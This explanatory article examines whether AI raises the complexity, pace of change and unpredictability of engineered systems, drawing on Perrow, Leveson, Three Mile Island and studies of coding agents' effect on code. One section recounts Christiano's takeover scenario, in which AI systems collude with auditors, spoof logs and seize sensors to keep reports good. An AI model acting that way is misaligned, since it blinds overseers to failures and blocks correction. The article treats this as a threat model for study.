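# How AI affects the complexity, pace of change and predictability of engineered systems

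## The claim, its premises and the terms it needs

An engineered system is a designed technical system together with the people and organisations that build, run and maintain it. A power grid is one, and so is a bank's payment software together with the programmers who repair it. Safety engineers have studied for decades how such systems fail. In the 2020s, some of them and some AI researchers have argued that artificial intelligence will make engineered systems harder to predict. On this view, AI makes systems more complicated and changes them faster, while people rely on them more and check them less. Others reply that AI can also test systems, simplify them and prove them correct, and that complicated technologies have often become safer with time.

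### AI as a part and AI as a builder

AI enters an engineered system by two routes, and the argument runs differently on each.

AI as a part is a trained model that makes decisions inside the running system. For example, a driving model in a car receives camera images and outputs steering and braking commands many times a second. A training process adjusted the model's internal numbers until its outputs fitted a large set of examples. Because engineers did not write the responses as rules, they learn what the model does largely by testing it.

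AI acts as a builder when it writes or changes a system's code, configuration or design, and the system then runs without it. Suppose a bank asks a coding agent (an AI program that edits files, runs tests and proposes changes to software with little human direction) to rewrite the service that moves money between accounts. The agent writes ordinary code and has no role in the service once it goes live. An engineer who wants to know why a payment failed can, given enough time, read the code line by line. The worry is mainly that there is a great deal of code and perhaps nobody has understood it.

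AI's role in building software has grown quickly. By September 2026, agents were writing the first draft of more than 40% of the pull requests (proposed sets of changes) on GitHub, the largest site where programmers store and share code, up from 17% in March (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*). This figure is a minimum, because GitHub counts a proposal only when it can detect that an agent started it. It is a share of proposals, not of lines of code.

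### How a change reaches service

A change to the bank's payment service follows the same path as most software changes. A programmer or an agent edits a copy of the code and opens a pull request, which shows every line added or removed. Agents now handle this stage largely by themselves. Kumari describes in *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity* how they take an instruction, work across several files, run tests and submit the result for review.

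Opening the pull request starts automated tests and scans for security holes. Some tests check the new code alone, and others, called integration tests, check that it still works with the programs and services around it, as Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU* explains. A reviewer, traditionally a colleague of the author, then reads the change and approves it, asks for alterations or rejects it. After approval, the team merges the change into the main body of code and releases it (puts it into service), often to a small share of customers first.

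Some faults get through. If customers notice payments disappearing, the bank has an incident, which is an unplanned disruption that someone must deal with at once. The quickest remedy is usually a rollback, in which engineers put the previous version back into service and look for the cause afterwards. A rollback does not recover money that the new code has already sent to the wrong account.

Scrutiny means checking, before or after release, by someone or something able to find a fault and stop or correct it. Tests, review, gradual release and monitoring are all forms of scrutiny. A trained model goes through a similar sequence, except that a reviewer cannot read the change. A new version of a driving model differs from the old one in a large set of numbers, and an engineer can learn almost nothing from comparing them about how the car will now behave at a junction.

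### Hazard, accident, reliability and safety

Safety engineers use "accident" and "hazard" in a stricter sense than usual. An accident is an unplanned or undesired event that results in a loss, such as deaths, injuries or damage to property; Thomas (2013) gives roughly this definition in a tutorial on hazard analysis. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to an accident if the surroundings are bad enough. This definition comes from Nancy Leveson, an MIT professor who wrote *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), and it directs attention to states that designers can work to rule out. For example, a car is in a hazardous state when it is travelling at speed while neither the driver nor the software is watching for crossing traffic. The carmaker can't control whether a lorry pulls out across the road, but it can control whether its car can enter that state.

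Reliability is the likelihood that a part meets its specification for a given time under given conditions. Safety is freedom from accidents, and it is a property of the whole system. The first of Leveson's lessons in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) is that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety.

Reliability is not necessary for safety, because a part can fail harmlessly. A railway signal that turns red whenever its wiring develops a fault will delay trains but not make them collide. Reliability is also not sufficient, because parts that all work as specified can be dangerous in combination. Suppose the bank's new payment service resends any request not answered within two seconds. The receiving bank's software carries out every request it gets, but on busy evenings it takes three seconds to answer. Both programs meet their specifications,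 and customers pay twice. Leveson (2004), in *Software System Safety*, calls such events system accidents. They arise from interactions among components and can happen even when no component has failed.

On 7 May 2016 a Tesla Model S running the company's AI-based Autopilot feature failed to brake for a tractor-trailer crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, and the driver, Joshua Brown, died. As Dobbe recounts, the US National Transportation Safety Board acknowledged errors by both drivers, but it also found that the car's control system "was not designed to, and could not" identify a truck crossing its path, and that the design let the driver disengage from driving for long stretches. The system lacked a constraint, such as one that kept Autopilot from operating where its inability to identify a crossing truck could kill someone, and neither finding describes a broken component.

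In passages of the book quoted in *System safety* (2018), Leveson therefore treats safety as "a control problem rather than a reliability problem". Engineers decide which states the system must never enter, then design technical or organisational controls to keep it out of them. Dobbe applies the idea to machine learning, advising engineers to expect models to fail and examine the fail-safes around them.

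A coding agent's pass rate on tests and a driving model's accuracy on images measure reliability. A high score is not enough to show that the system is safe. A system with a low score is not necessarily dangerous either, because a limit on transfers or an independent emergency brake may keep the model's errors from causing harm.

### The argument and the replies to it

The parts of the argument are scattered over a number of works. Assembled, they run like this:

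1. AI raises the complexity of engineered systems.
2. AI speeds up the rate at which those systems change.
3. More comes to depend on presumed correct behaviour, which is behaviour that others rely on without evidence in proportion to what depends on it.
4. Scrutiny falls relative to the amount that needs it.
5. Engineered systems therefore become less predictable, and large accidents become likelier.

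*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) states that when AI is part of a system, more complex AI components with a broader role make the system harder to understand and so lead to more "normal accidents". This is the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for accidents that are unavoidable because a system is complex and its parts are closely connected. When AI is used to build systems, the reasoning is that organisations will write more code and connect more things together because code costs little to write.

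The pace of change matters because evidence about a system becomes less relevant as the system changes. A test that the payment service passed on Monday applies to Monday's version, and each later change makes the result a little less informative about the current one. Meanwhile, reliance on a service tends to grow. When a service has run for a year without trouble, engineers build other services that assume it works, and few of them will find out what was tested.

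The premise about scrutiny concerns the amount of review per change. If a company's programmers and agents produce four times as many changes while its reviewers put in twice the hours, each change gets half the attention it used to, even though the company does more reviewing in total. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an account of how the AI company uses its own model, Claude, anticipates a similar problem, saying that human review becomes the bottleneck if people cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it. A bottleneck does not necessarily reduce scrutiny. The company can let changes queue, hire reviewers, have another AI do the reviewing, or approve changes without proper review. Only the last clearly supports the premise, and much of the disagreement is about how to count review by an AI.

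No premise is enough on its own. Added complexity does little harm if checking keeps up with it, and presuming that a system behaves correctly does no harm as long as the presumption is right. The conclusion also has two parts, reduced predictability and large accidents, and the first can be true without the second. Predictability is how well someone can say in advance what a system will do, how often it will fail or where its failures will occur. A system could surprise its engineers every week and never hurt anybody if its failures stayed small. Surprises lead to large accidents only if failures spread from one part to the next, or affect many users at once because they all run the same part.

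The opposing case answers each step:

1. AI also makes it cheap to do the simplifying and repair that programmers put off: Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude delivered more than 800 fixes for a single class of errors, work that an engineer estimated at four human years.
2. Faster change includes faster repair, and a team that releases small changes often can find a bad one and reverse it sooner.
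3. People have always relied on parts they could not check themselves, and a long record of good service is evidence.
4. AI can read every change, which no human team manages, and Anthropic found in retrospect that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service.
5. Complicated technologies can become much safer, as they did in aviation, where Leveson, in *Safety-III*, credits an approach based on systems theory with significantly lower accident rates.

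Leveson's work thus supports both sides. It explains why a system made of good parts can still be unsafe, and it gives the best example of an industry that dealt with the problem. That example applies to AI only to the extent that the builders of AI systems do comparable work.

### The claim in discussions of catastrophic risk

Most of the argument so far could apply to bank outages. It also appears in writing about society-wide disasters, in two versions that are easy to confuse.

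One version of the claim concerns organisations. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that catastrophic accidents can happen without malice or even competition. When the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in January 1986, the space race with the Soviet Union had largely died down. At Chernobyl, in the same year, an ill-prepared night shift mishandled a safety test at a state-run plant. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a maintenance tag covered the lights that would have shown operators that a critical valve was closed. The paper contends that AI is in a worse position than nuclear power was, because AI developers lack the kind of well-established theory that reactor engineers had.

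Its most telling example comes from OpenAI, where researchers accidentally flipped the sign of the reward, the score that training pushes a model to increase, during a code cleanup. They were training the model to write helpful, uplifting text, but overnight it began to produce hateful and sexually explicit text, and nobody stopped the training. An ordinary code edit had altered a trained model, so the builders' mistake had become a fault in a part. This fault was obvious, but a subtler one could last longer. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the widely used security software OpenSSL, went unnoticed for years.

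The *Overview* also describes a loop that connects the premises. As problems grow more complex and fast-paced, people hand more functions to AI out of convenience and lose the skill to check work they no longer do. The AI adds to the complexity and the pace, and in time the only workable response may be to rely on AI still more.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) restates the organisational case using *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as examples. It adds that an organisation can comply fully with its own safety processes and still cause a catastrophe. Cases picked because they ended in disaster help explain how disasters happen, but they are poor evidence of how often. The *Overview* itself points to organisations that run reactors, aircraft carriers and air traffic control without catastrophe. It recommends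 their habits, such as studying near misses, but warns that AI will require more.

The other version comes from Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. In a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano argues that a world with AI systems at work becomes hard for people to understand because the systems are numerous and fast, and each has processed far more data about its domain than any person has. He adds that people who deploy an AI system now often have to understand its domain quite well, but that this work could also be automated.

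Christiano has also written the idea as a story. Automated systems run factories, design machines, invest money and audit one another, until people can judge them only by results. After early scandals, including one in which a factory colludes with its auditors, society sensibly adds more sensors and audits the auditors. Machines build those safeguards too, and people come to understand them no better than they understand the factories. Eventually the systems for detecting trouble fail, and no report shows the failure.

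One answer to this comes from ordinary engineering experience. Technology is already too complicated for any one person to understand, but somebody understands each layer, and tight limits on cost and weight leave designers little room for hidden functions. This answer is weaker against errors of omission. A design system that optimises a car for its crash tests might remove every piece of structure that no test requires. The car would then do well in the tests but could fail in a kind of crash that nobody had tested.

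The organisational version requires only mistakes. Christiano's story also requires AI systems that have learned to secure good reports and that finally seize the sensors to keep the reports good. A 2026 essay that borrows the title *Engineering a Safer World* applies Leveson's approach to AI of this kind and argues that a capable system could in principle act on any level of the hierarchy meant to control it, for instance through lobbying that erodes regulatory oversight or through spoofed logs that mislead the company running it. Evidence that AI makes systems more complex, or that people check them less, is relevant to both versions, but it does not show that any AI system would try to deceive its overseers.

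## Complexity and coupling in theories of accidents

The view that AI will bring more large accidents draws on normal accident theory, which Charles Perrow set out in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. Perrow had nuclear plants, aircraft and chemical works in mind, and engineers and other sociologists have argued ever since about whether accidents in such systems are inevitable.

### Perrow's two dimensions

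Designs, equipment, procedures and operators all fail now and then, so engineers add alarms, buffers and backups. Perrow, in *Accidents, Normal* (2001), argues that two or more failures, perhaps small ones, occasionally combine in a way no designer anticipated and get past these safeguards. If the trouble also spreads quickly, it can bring down part or all of the system. Perrow calls this a system accident, or a normal accident. "Normal" means that the possibility is built into the system, though such accidents may be very rare.

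Two properties determine how exposed a system is to accidents. Interactive complexity is the degree to which parts of a system can affect one another in ways its designers and operators did not foresee. It tends to be high where one component serves several others, where there are many feedback loops, and where operators have to infer what is happening from indirect readings. Perrow calls systems with little interactive complexity linear. Tight coupling is a lack of slack, so that a disturbance in one part reaches others before anyone can step in. In such a process the steps can't be delayed, and a failed part has a substitute only if the designer provided one.

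Perrow draws these as a grid, with interactions running from linear to complex along one side and coupling from loose to tight along the other. Each quarter has its typical members:

- **Linear and loose:** an assembly line. A failure in the middle will not interact unexpectedly with one near the end, and the work can usually wait while someone fixes it.
- **Linear and tight:** a dam. When it fails, people can see what gave way, but they cannot isolate the failure.
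- **Complex and loose:** a university. Its parts affect one another in unexpected ways, but another teacher can take a class and a dean can delay or withdraw a bad decision.
- **Complex and tight:** a nuclear plant. Its subsystems interact, its operators see most of it only through instruments, and its core has to be cooled without a break.

Perrow thought that systems in the last quarter with the potential to kill hundreds of people should be abandoned, scaled back or completely redesigned.

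### Three Mile Island

The theory grew out of the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which some investigators attributed to operator error. The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* accepts that the operators could have kept the incident small, but concludes that the fundamental causes were the factors that confused them.

The plant had two circuits of water. One carried heat from the reactor core, and the other used that heat to make steam for the turbine. At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the main pumps feeding the second circuit stopped. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically. This was the intended response, but a reactor keeps giving off heat after it shuts down.

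Emergency pumps started to replace the missing water, but no water got through because the valves on both emergency lines were closed, in breach of the plant's licence. Fourteen seconds into the accident, an operator saw that the pumps were running but missed the two lights showing that the valves were closed. A maintenance tag hid one light, and nobody knows why the operator missed the other.

Meanwhile, pressure in the reactor's own circuit rose, and a relief valve opened to reduce it. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and cooling water poured out. The control panel showed the valve as closed because the indicator responded to the electrical signal sent to the valve, not to its position. Staff might have recognized the leak from the heat of the pipe beyond the valve, but the Kemeny Commission found that the pipe had been hot for weeks. Company procedures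 required staff to shut a backup valve at such temperatures, but they had not.

The operators then cut back the emergency injection of water into the reactor. Perrow points out that they had been trained to do this, and that pockets of steam could produce misleading readings that the designers had not considered. Three Mile Island Alert's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, a campaign group's copy of the official narrative, records that the valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons escaped, more than a third of what the cooling system held. The company would have suffered little more than an inconvenience if the valve had closed, or if the operators had shut the backup valve or left the injection pumps on.

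About two hours into the Three Mile Island accident, someone who had just arrived worked out what was wrong. More than half the core melted. The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* reports that the small releases of radiation had no detectable health effects.

Perrow counts four failures in the Three Mile Island accident, and the operators could easily have handled any one of them if it had occurred by itself. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The NRC's *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), issued eight days after the accident, lists six. The number depends on how an analyst separates the faults, but on either count a combination of small faults caused the damage.

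The combination of failures at Three Mile Island may have been foreseeable. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer. The water-level reading rose while the pressure fell, and operators there also interfered with the emergency injection. The consequences were minor because the plant was running at only 9% power and operators shut the backup valve after about 20 minutes. The Kemeny Commission found that the manufacturer and the NRC had disregarded several warnings that operators needed clear instructions for such events. The people in the control room at Three Mile Island did not foresee the accident, but Perrow's pessimism depends on such accidents being closer to unforeseeable.

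### How safety devices add complexity

A safety device is one more part that can fail or affect the parts around it. In 1966 a piece of zirconium broke off inside the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. Engineers had installed the piece as an additional safety feature (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011, *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*).

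A backup also adds less protection if it tends to fail when the main part does. Suppose a joint has two seals, each of which fails once in 100 uses. If the failures are independent, the seals will fail together once in 10,000 uses. If cold weather stiffens both, the second seal adds very little. On the space shuttle *Challenger*, the failure of the first seal led to the failure of the second. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) write in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the backup also made the managers overconfident, which contributed to their decision to launch in the cold.

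Duplication protects best against parts wearing out or breaking at random. It does little against a mistake in the design, because both copies contain the mistake. This limits its value for software, which doesn't wear out. Two copies of a payment program with the same bug will make the same wrong payment.

### Leveson's alternative

Leveson and colleagues accept that complexity and coupling raise risk, but they object that Perrow treats redundancy as the main way to make a system safer and so concludes that every attempt at safety adds complexity. Engineers have better methods, many of which make a system simpler. They can replace a hazardous material with a harmless one, separate parts that need not interact, or fit an interlock that cuts the power when someone opens a door. *System safety* gives the example of storing radioactive solutions in containers that workers cannot place close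 enough together to start a chain reaction, so engineers need not predict every way a worker might misplace one.

Leveson treats safety as a control problem in which the controllers include managers and regulators as well as software and operators. Each controller works from a model of the system, either a program's internal variables or a person's idea of what is going on, and needs feedback to keep that model accurate. NASA's Mars Polar Lander was lost because its software's model was wrong. When the lander's legs unfolded during the descent, their sensors produced brief false signals, as engineers would expect. The software registered these signals as a landing and shut off the engines. The legs and the software both met their specifications, but the designers had not accounted for the interaction between them.

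The same account fits the accident at Three Mile Island. The operators believed that the valve was closed because the panel showed that the command to close it had been sent, but not whether it had closed. A sensor on the valve itself would have given them that information.

Leveson's theory is hard to refute with case studies, because after any accident an investigator can find some control that was missing. Its value depends on whether engineers who use it find the missing controls before an accident. Leveson and Perrow disagree less than it first appears, since Perrow also recommends redesigning dangerous systems to be more linear and more loosely coupled. Dulac and colleagues maintain that simpler, decoupled designs can usually achieve the same basic goals, though often with some loss of function or efficiency. Perrow doubts that the people who commission dangerous systems will accept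 that loss.

### Organisations with few accidents

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that ran hazardous systems with few accidents, among them US aircraft carriers, air traffic control and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. Their work became known as high-reliability research. They found that staff in these organisations worry about small failures, distrust simple explanations and let people with relevant experience make decisions in a crisis. On a carrier, for example, even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing.

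Perrow saw a dilemma in complex, tightly coupled systems. They need central control, because tight coupling requires fast and uniform responses, but they also need local discretion, because complexity leads to unexpected interactions that only the people near the equipment can make sense of. Perrow thought that an organisation could hardly provide both. High-reliability researchers replied that it can, if it trains everyone in the same goals and procedures and then trusts them to act.

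The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against accidents and near misses in the US nuclear weapons system. By Perrow's account, Sagan found high-reliability theory inadequate. The organisations involved protected their own interests, often failed to learn from accidents and sometimes drew lessons that made matters worse. Yet no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident, and Leveson and colleagues say the same near misses could be evidence of either luck or robust defences.

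They criticise the Berkeley research too. Studying organisations chosen for their good records does not show that their habits caused those records. The organisations also had unusual advantages: they understood their technology almost completely, it changed slowly, and safety was often the purpose of the work. The critics argue that air traffic control is not tightly coupled, because its designers keep aircraft far apart and divide the sky into sectors that interact little. This criticism has less force against Diablo Canyon, since a nuclear plant is Perrow's standard example of a complex, tightly coupled system.

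The sailor's authority to stop a landing works because stopping one over an empty sea is nearly always safe. At a busy airport, a pilot who breaks off a landing can come too close to an aircraft taking off from another runway.

AI companies can copy the habits of aircraft carrier crews more easily than the conditions those crews work in. A driving model lacks both of the technical advantages that the Berkeley researchers described if its maker retrains it every few months and nobody fully understands how it works.

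### Applying the theory to AI

Three works apply Perrow's theory directly to AI, mainly as part of a running system, and all three conclude that AI raises complexity. Maas (2018), in *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’*, attributes this to opacity. When a system that contains a trained model fails, it may be unclear whether the fault lies in a sensor, the training data, a malicious input or something else. Opacity also makes near misses hard to recognise, so operators may get few warnings before a serious failure.

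*Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2023) gives an example from machine translation. Older systems worked in stages, and engineers could check the output of each stage before passing it on. A single neural network now does the whole job, so engineers can no longer make those checks. The essay also cites the 175 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, in the language model GPT-3. This is weaker evidence, because interactive complexity depends on a model's connections with the rest of the system. A small model that controls several valves may have more of these connections than a very large one that only suggests replies to a clerk. Neither the size of a model nor the code complexity of a program measures interactive complexity directly.

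Maas considers many AI applications tightly coupled because they act quickly and over networks. In high-frequency trading, for example, a person watching may have no time to intervene. Safety monitors do not necessarily help, since they add more parts to the system and can encourage operators to trust it too much. Five years later, Bianchi and colleagues judged instead that AI was complex but not yet tightly coupled, because few systems fed one model's output into another. They expected this to change, and AI agents now routinely call other programs and other models.

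*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), by Williams and Yampolskiy, offers a way to settle such disagreements case by case. For each thing the AI can affect, an analyst scores the coupling and the complexity of the interactions around it. The analyst also estimates how long an output takes to have an effect, how well people can observe the system, how often they look, and how easily they can correct a fault. High coupling with complex interactions gets the worst rating for accident risk. The analyst separately scores the energy in the system and the "knowledge gap", which is how far the use of a technology exceeds people's understanding of it.

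*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* includes a robot vacuum cleaner among its worked examples. It rates the accident risk as medium for the robot's movement through a house and low for its effect on the cleanliness of the floor. The paper put the maximum damage from the movement at about $200. Before publication, a similar robot became tangled in the hair of someone sleeping on the floor, who needed help from paramedics. The paper says this was more harm than its analysis had treated as possible. The analysis did include the risk that small changes in a room could greatly alter the robot's path, but not the risk that the robot might run into a person lying on the floor.

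Maas accepts that people can loosen the coupling, as do Bianchi and colleagues. Maas notes that when an algorithm advises on prison sentences, courts work slowly enough to leave time to spot errors, although the advice may well be biased. Bianchi and colleagues suggest that a car that takes spoken instructions should ask its user to confirm an operation before carrying it out. These examples support Leveson's point that coupling is a property of a particular design, not of a whole technology.

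The theory needs some adjustment when AI builds a system, because a coding agent's own opacity then matters less than the connections it has written. But the agent may make the same mistake in many programs. A partial precedent is the year 2000 problem, when many computers shared a fault in how they stored dates. Engineers repaired most of them in advance. Cash machines, power plants and traffic lights still failed in places, but Perrow observes that these failures stayed isolated, which suggested that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought. People had also spent years looking for the fault and knew when it would appear.

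### Whether the theory is circular

Perrow defined complex interactions partly as ones that people do not expect and cannot immediately understand. If "complex" means "hard to understand", then complex systems surprise the people who run them by definition, and the theory provides no information about accidents.

The ratings on Perrow's grid may also be circular. Leveson and colleagues quote a footnote in which Perrow admits that the ratings may have been "inferred from a rough idea of the frequency of system accidents". If so, an industry would be rated as loosely coupled because it has few accidents. Leveson and colleagues also note that some placements don't match the accident record. Mining sits low on the grid but has historically been very dangerous, while commercial aircraft, which the grid rates as complex and tightly coupled, have a remarkably low accident rate. The mismatch arises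 partly because the grid ignores how much harm a system can do, which is limited for a bakery, however complex it is.

People have often used the theory circularly, but a careful study can avoid this by rating designs on features that an engineer can observe before looking at their accidents. Perrow reports that a 1999 study by Wolf and Berniker, which measured complexity and coupling in the petroleum industry, supported the theory.

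Much of the argument about AI has the same fault. A trained model is opaque, so a system that contains one is harder to understand, but this restates the premise and leaves open whether accidents become more common. Some of the other properties on the lists don't depend on anyone's understanding, such as the number of components that use a model's output and the number of seconds before that output takes effect. None of the three works compares such measures with accident rates. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* reviews 92 incidents in a public database and finds some malicious intent in only 8, but nobody can calculate an accident rate from that count without knowing how many AI systems were in use.

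### Inevitable, but how often?

Any accident with a fixed chance of happening each year will almost certainly happen given enough time. If the yearly chance is *p*, the chance of at least one accident in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which approaches 1 as *n* grows. Over thirty years, the chance is about 26% if *p* is 1%, but about 0.3% if *p* is one in 10,000. An accident is "inevitable" in both systems, even though one is far more dangerous than the other over that period. In a reconciliation of the two theories quoted in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, Shrivastava and colleagues write that "inevitability is immaterial for practical purposes".

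The claim that complex, tightly coupled systems will eventually have accidents is also hard to refute, because however long a system runs without an accident, one could still happen later. Bianchi and colleagues' conclusion that a normal accident involving AI is only a matter of time has this problem. A testable version would be that, among systems with similar hazards, those that score higher on complexity and coupling have more accidents per year of operation.

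The inevitability of accidents matters more for AI than for reactors because a popular model runs so many times. A fault that appears once in ten million decisions might never occur in a single machine, but it would happen about once a day in a service that makes ten million decisions a day. This volume also lets engineers measure the failure rate quickly, if they can recognise failures and the model stays the same for long enough. Maas's point about unrecognised near misses casts doubt on whether they can recognise failures.

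Failures can also be frequent without catastrophes being frequent. After the Bhopal disaster of 1984, when gas from a chemical plant in India killed thousands of people, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years with the same catastrophic potential. Perrow explains that the other conditions for a catastrophe, such as an unwarned population living downwind, were absent. He also attributes Bhopal, Chernobyl and *Challenger* to large, avoidable mistakes, and doesn't count any of them as a true system accident. For writers on AI, these disasters are good evidence about negligence and poor management, but not about accidents that complexity makes inevitable.

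### The aviation counterexample

Commercial aviation looks like the clearest exception to the theory. Perrow classed aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, but acknowledged that civil aviation's accident rate had fallen and that flying was safer than being at home. In the same article, Perrow expected the growth of air travel to guarantee catastrophic accidents every month. These statements are compatible because if the number of flights triples while the accident rate halves, the number of accidents still rises by half.

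Aviation's falling accident rate refutes the idea that more advanced technology must mean more accidents. It is weaker evidence against Perrow's theory, because some of the advances reduced the complexity and coupling that he blames for accidents. Jet engines are less complex than the piston engines they replaced, and rules that keep aircraft in separate lanes loosened the coupling of air traffic. Leveson and colleagues say that air traffic control is as safe as it is because its designers decoupled it. These changes do count against Perrow's description of accidents as "inevitable", since people made a dangerous system simpler and less tightly coupled without giving it up.

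AI components resemble aviation more in some uses than in others. Maas expects companies in transport and healthcare to share lessons about accidents because they all have an interest in safe operation, whereas armies and hackers gain from speed and secrecy. Even in transport, AI differs from aviation in its pace of change. Leveson and colleagues reported in 2009 that air traffic control had stayed essentially the same for 30 years, partly because nobody had managed to introduce new technology safely. This gave controllers a long time to learn how their system behaved, but it also led to congestion.

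A coding agent can help make a system more tightly or more loosely coupled. It can make it easy for a bank to connect its payment service to twenty others, and just as easy to add a limit on daily transfers or a queue that holds large payments for an hour. The queue would give staff time to catch a fault, but it would also delay every legitimate large payment.

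## Whether AI makes software more complex

A coding agent can simplify software or complicate it, so only measurement can show which it does in practice. Nearly all the measurements so far concern AI that builds software, and most rely on scores that a program computes from source code.

### What a complexity score counts

Code complexity scores mostly count branches, the points where a program can take more than one path. The ten lines of Python below are a simplified version of what the bank's payment service might contain.

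```python
def send_payment(account, amount, retries):
    if account.frozen:
        return "refused"
    if amount > account.balance:
        return "refused"
    for attempt in range(retries):
        reply = other_bank.send(account, amount)
        if reply == "ok":
            return "sent"
    return "failed"
```

Cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe proposed in 1976, is the number of independent paths through a function. In simple code it equals the number of decisions plus one. This function scores 5 because it has four decisions: whether the account is frozen, whether it holds enough money, whether to try again, and whether the other bank accepted the payment.

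Cognitive complexity is meant to measure how hard code is for a person to follow, so it adds a penalty for nesting. The first three decisions count 1 each and the check inside the loop counts 2, so the total is again 5. If a programmer nested each of the four decisions inside the one before it, the cyclomatic score would stay at 5 but the cognitive score would rise to 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10.

The most dangerous thing about this function is that it resends requests, which can make customers pay twice, as in the earlier example of a system accident. Neither score measures this danger, because it depends on the other bank's software, which these ten lines don't show. A system of twenty services could therefore have high interactive complexity in Perrow's sense even if each service scored 5.

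The scores also don't measure whether anyone understands the code. Someone who has maintained a function for ten years may be able to change it safely even if it scores 30, while a team may be baffled by a function that scores 5 if an agent wrote it and nobody read it.

A project's total score also grows with its length, since two copies of the function above together score 10. A rising total can mean that the code has become more convoluted, or only that there is more of it.

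### Projects that adopted Cursor

He, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, estimated what happened to open-source projects after they adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in coding agent. They searched GitHub for the configuration files that developers write to guide Cursor, and treated the date of a project's first such file as its adoption date. They found 806 projects with at least ten stars (bookmarks from users), and most of these projects adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025. They chose 1,380 projects that had not adopted Cursor as controls, matching them on programming language and on activity in the preceding months.

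The researchers used difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in projects that adopted AI with the change in projects that did not. A before-and-after comparison of the adopters alone would not separate the effect of AI from the growth that software projects tend to show anyway, and a comparison of the two groups at one moment would not account for any differences that existed before adoption.

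In a hypothetical example, an adopting project's total complexity rises by 54% over six months, from 2,000 to 3,080, while the complexity of similar projects without Cursor rises by 10%. If the adopter's complexity had also risen by 10%, it would have reached 2,200. The estimated effect of Cursor is therefore a 40% increase (3,080 ÷ 2,200 = 1.40).

The estimate is right only if the two groups would have kept growing in parallel without Cursor. Nobody can observe that, but the groups did grow in parallel before adoption. He and colleagues used a refined version of the method that handles projects adopting at different times. It fits a model to the months without Cursor, uses the model to predict how each adopter would have continued without it, and averages the differences between the predictions and the actual results.

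Adopters added three to five times as many lines of code in their first month with Cursor, but this gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from static analysis, which checks code for likely bugs, security holes and maintenance problems without running it, rose by 30.3% on average. Total cognitive complexity rose by 41.6%. Both stayed high. The share of duplicated code did not change significantly.

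He et al. connect the later slowdown to these increases. Their model's coefficient for complexity, −0.718, implies that when a project's complexity doubles, it adds 39% fewer lines in the following month than it otherwise would have (2^−0.718 ≈ 0.61). The paper's text gives 64.5% because it inverts the ratio. The coefficient for warnings implies that doubling them reduces the lines added by about a third.

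This explains only part of the slowdown. The researchers estimate that complexity would have had to rise by about 300%, or warnings by about 500%, to cancel the speed gained from Cursor. They also suspect that many developers started out enthusiastic about Cursor, became frustrated with it on harder work and used it less. Projects whose developers continued to revise their Cursor files kept some of the extra speed.

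The median project in the study had three contributors, so the results may not carry over to a bank with compulsory reviews and a testing department. Configuration files show that somebody set up Cursor, not how much the team used it. When He and colleagues looked only at projects where the people who had edited those files made at least 80% of the commits (saved changes), the effects on warnings and complexity were larger, which makes Cursor a more likely cause. Some of the controls probably used other AI tools, so the study compares Cursor with the ordinary practice of the time, not with programming by hand. Its data end in August 2025, when models were much weaker than those of late 2026.

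### Whether more code explains the rise

*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026), a follow-up study, applied the same method to agents that open pull requests by themselves, such as Codex, Devin and Claude Code. Most of the projects began accepting agents' work in the spring or summer of 2025. The researchers separated the 117 projects that had already used an AI code editor from the 401 that showed no sign of having used one.

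| Estimated change after adoption | Cursor (He and colleagues) | Agents, no earlier AI editor (Agarwal and colleagues) | Agents, after an AI editor (Agarwal and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines added per month | +28.6% | +76.6% | −6.3%* |
| Static-analysis warnings | +30.3% | +17.7% | +19.0%* |
| Total cognitive complexity | +41.6% | +34.9% | +42.9% |

\* Not statistically distinguishable from zero.

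Much of the rise in the Cursor study came from projects getting bigger. When He and colleagues controlled for codebase size, Cursor no longer had a detectable effect on warnings, but it still raised complexity by 9%. That figure is not directly comparable with 41.6%, because its model also controls for the previous month's complexity. It does suggest, as the researchers also concluded, that the code was more convoluted and that there was more of it.

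The evidence seems stronger for projects that already had an AI editor, since their complexity rose by 43% although they added no more code than expected. But two months before these projects first used an agent, their complexity was already higher than the model predicted, so something else may have started the rise. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that such early differences weaken the case for cause and effect. This group also had only 73 controls.

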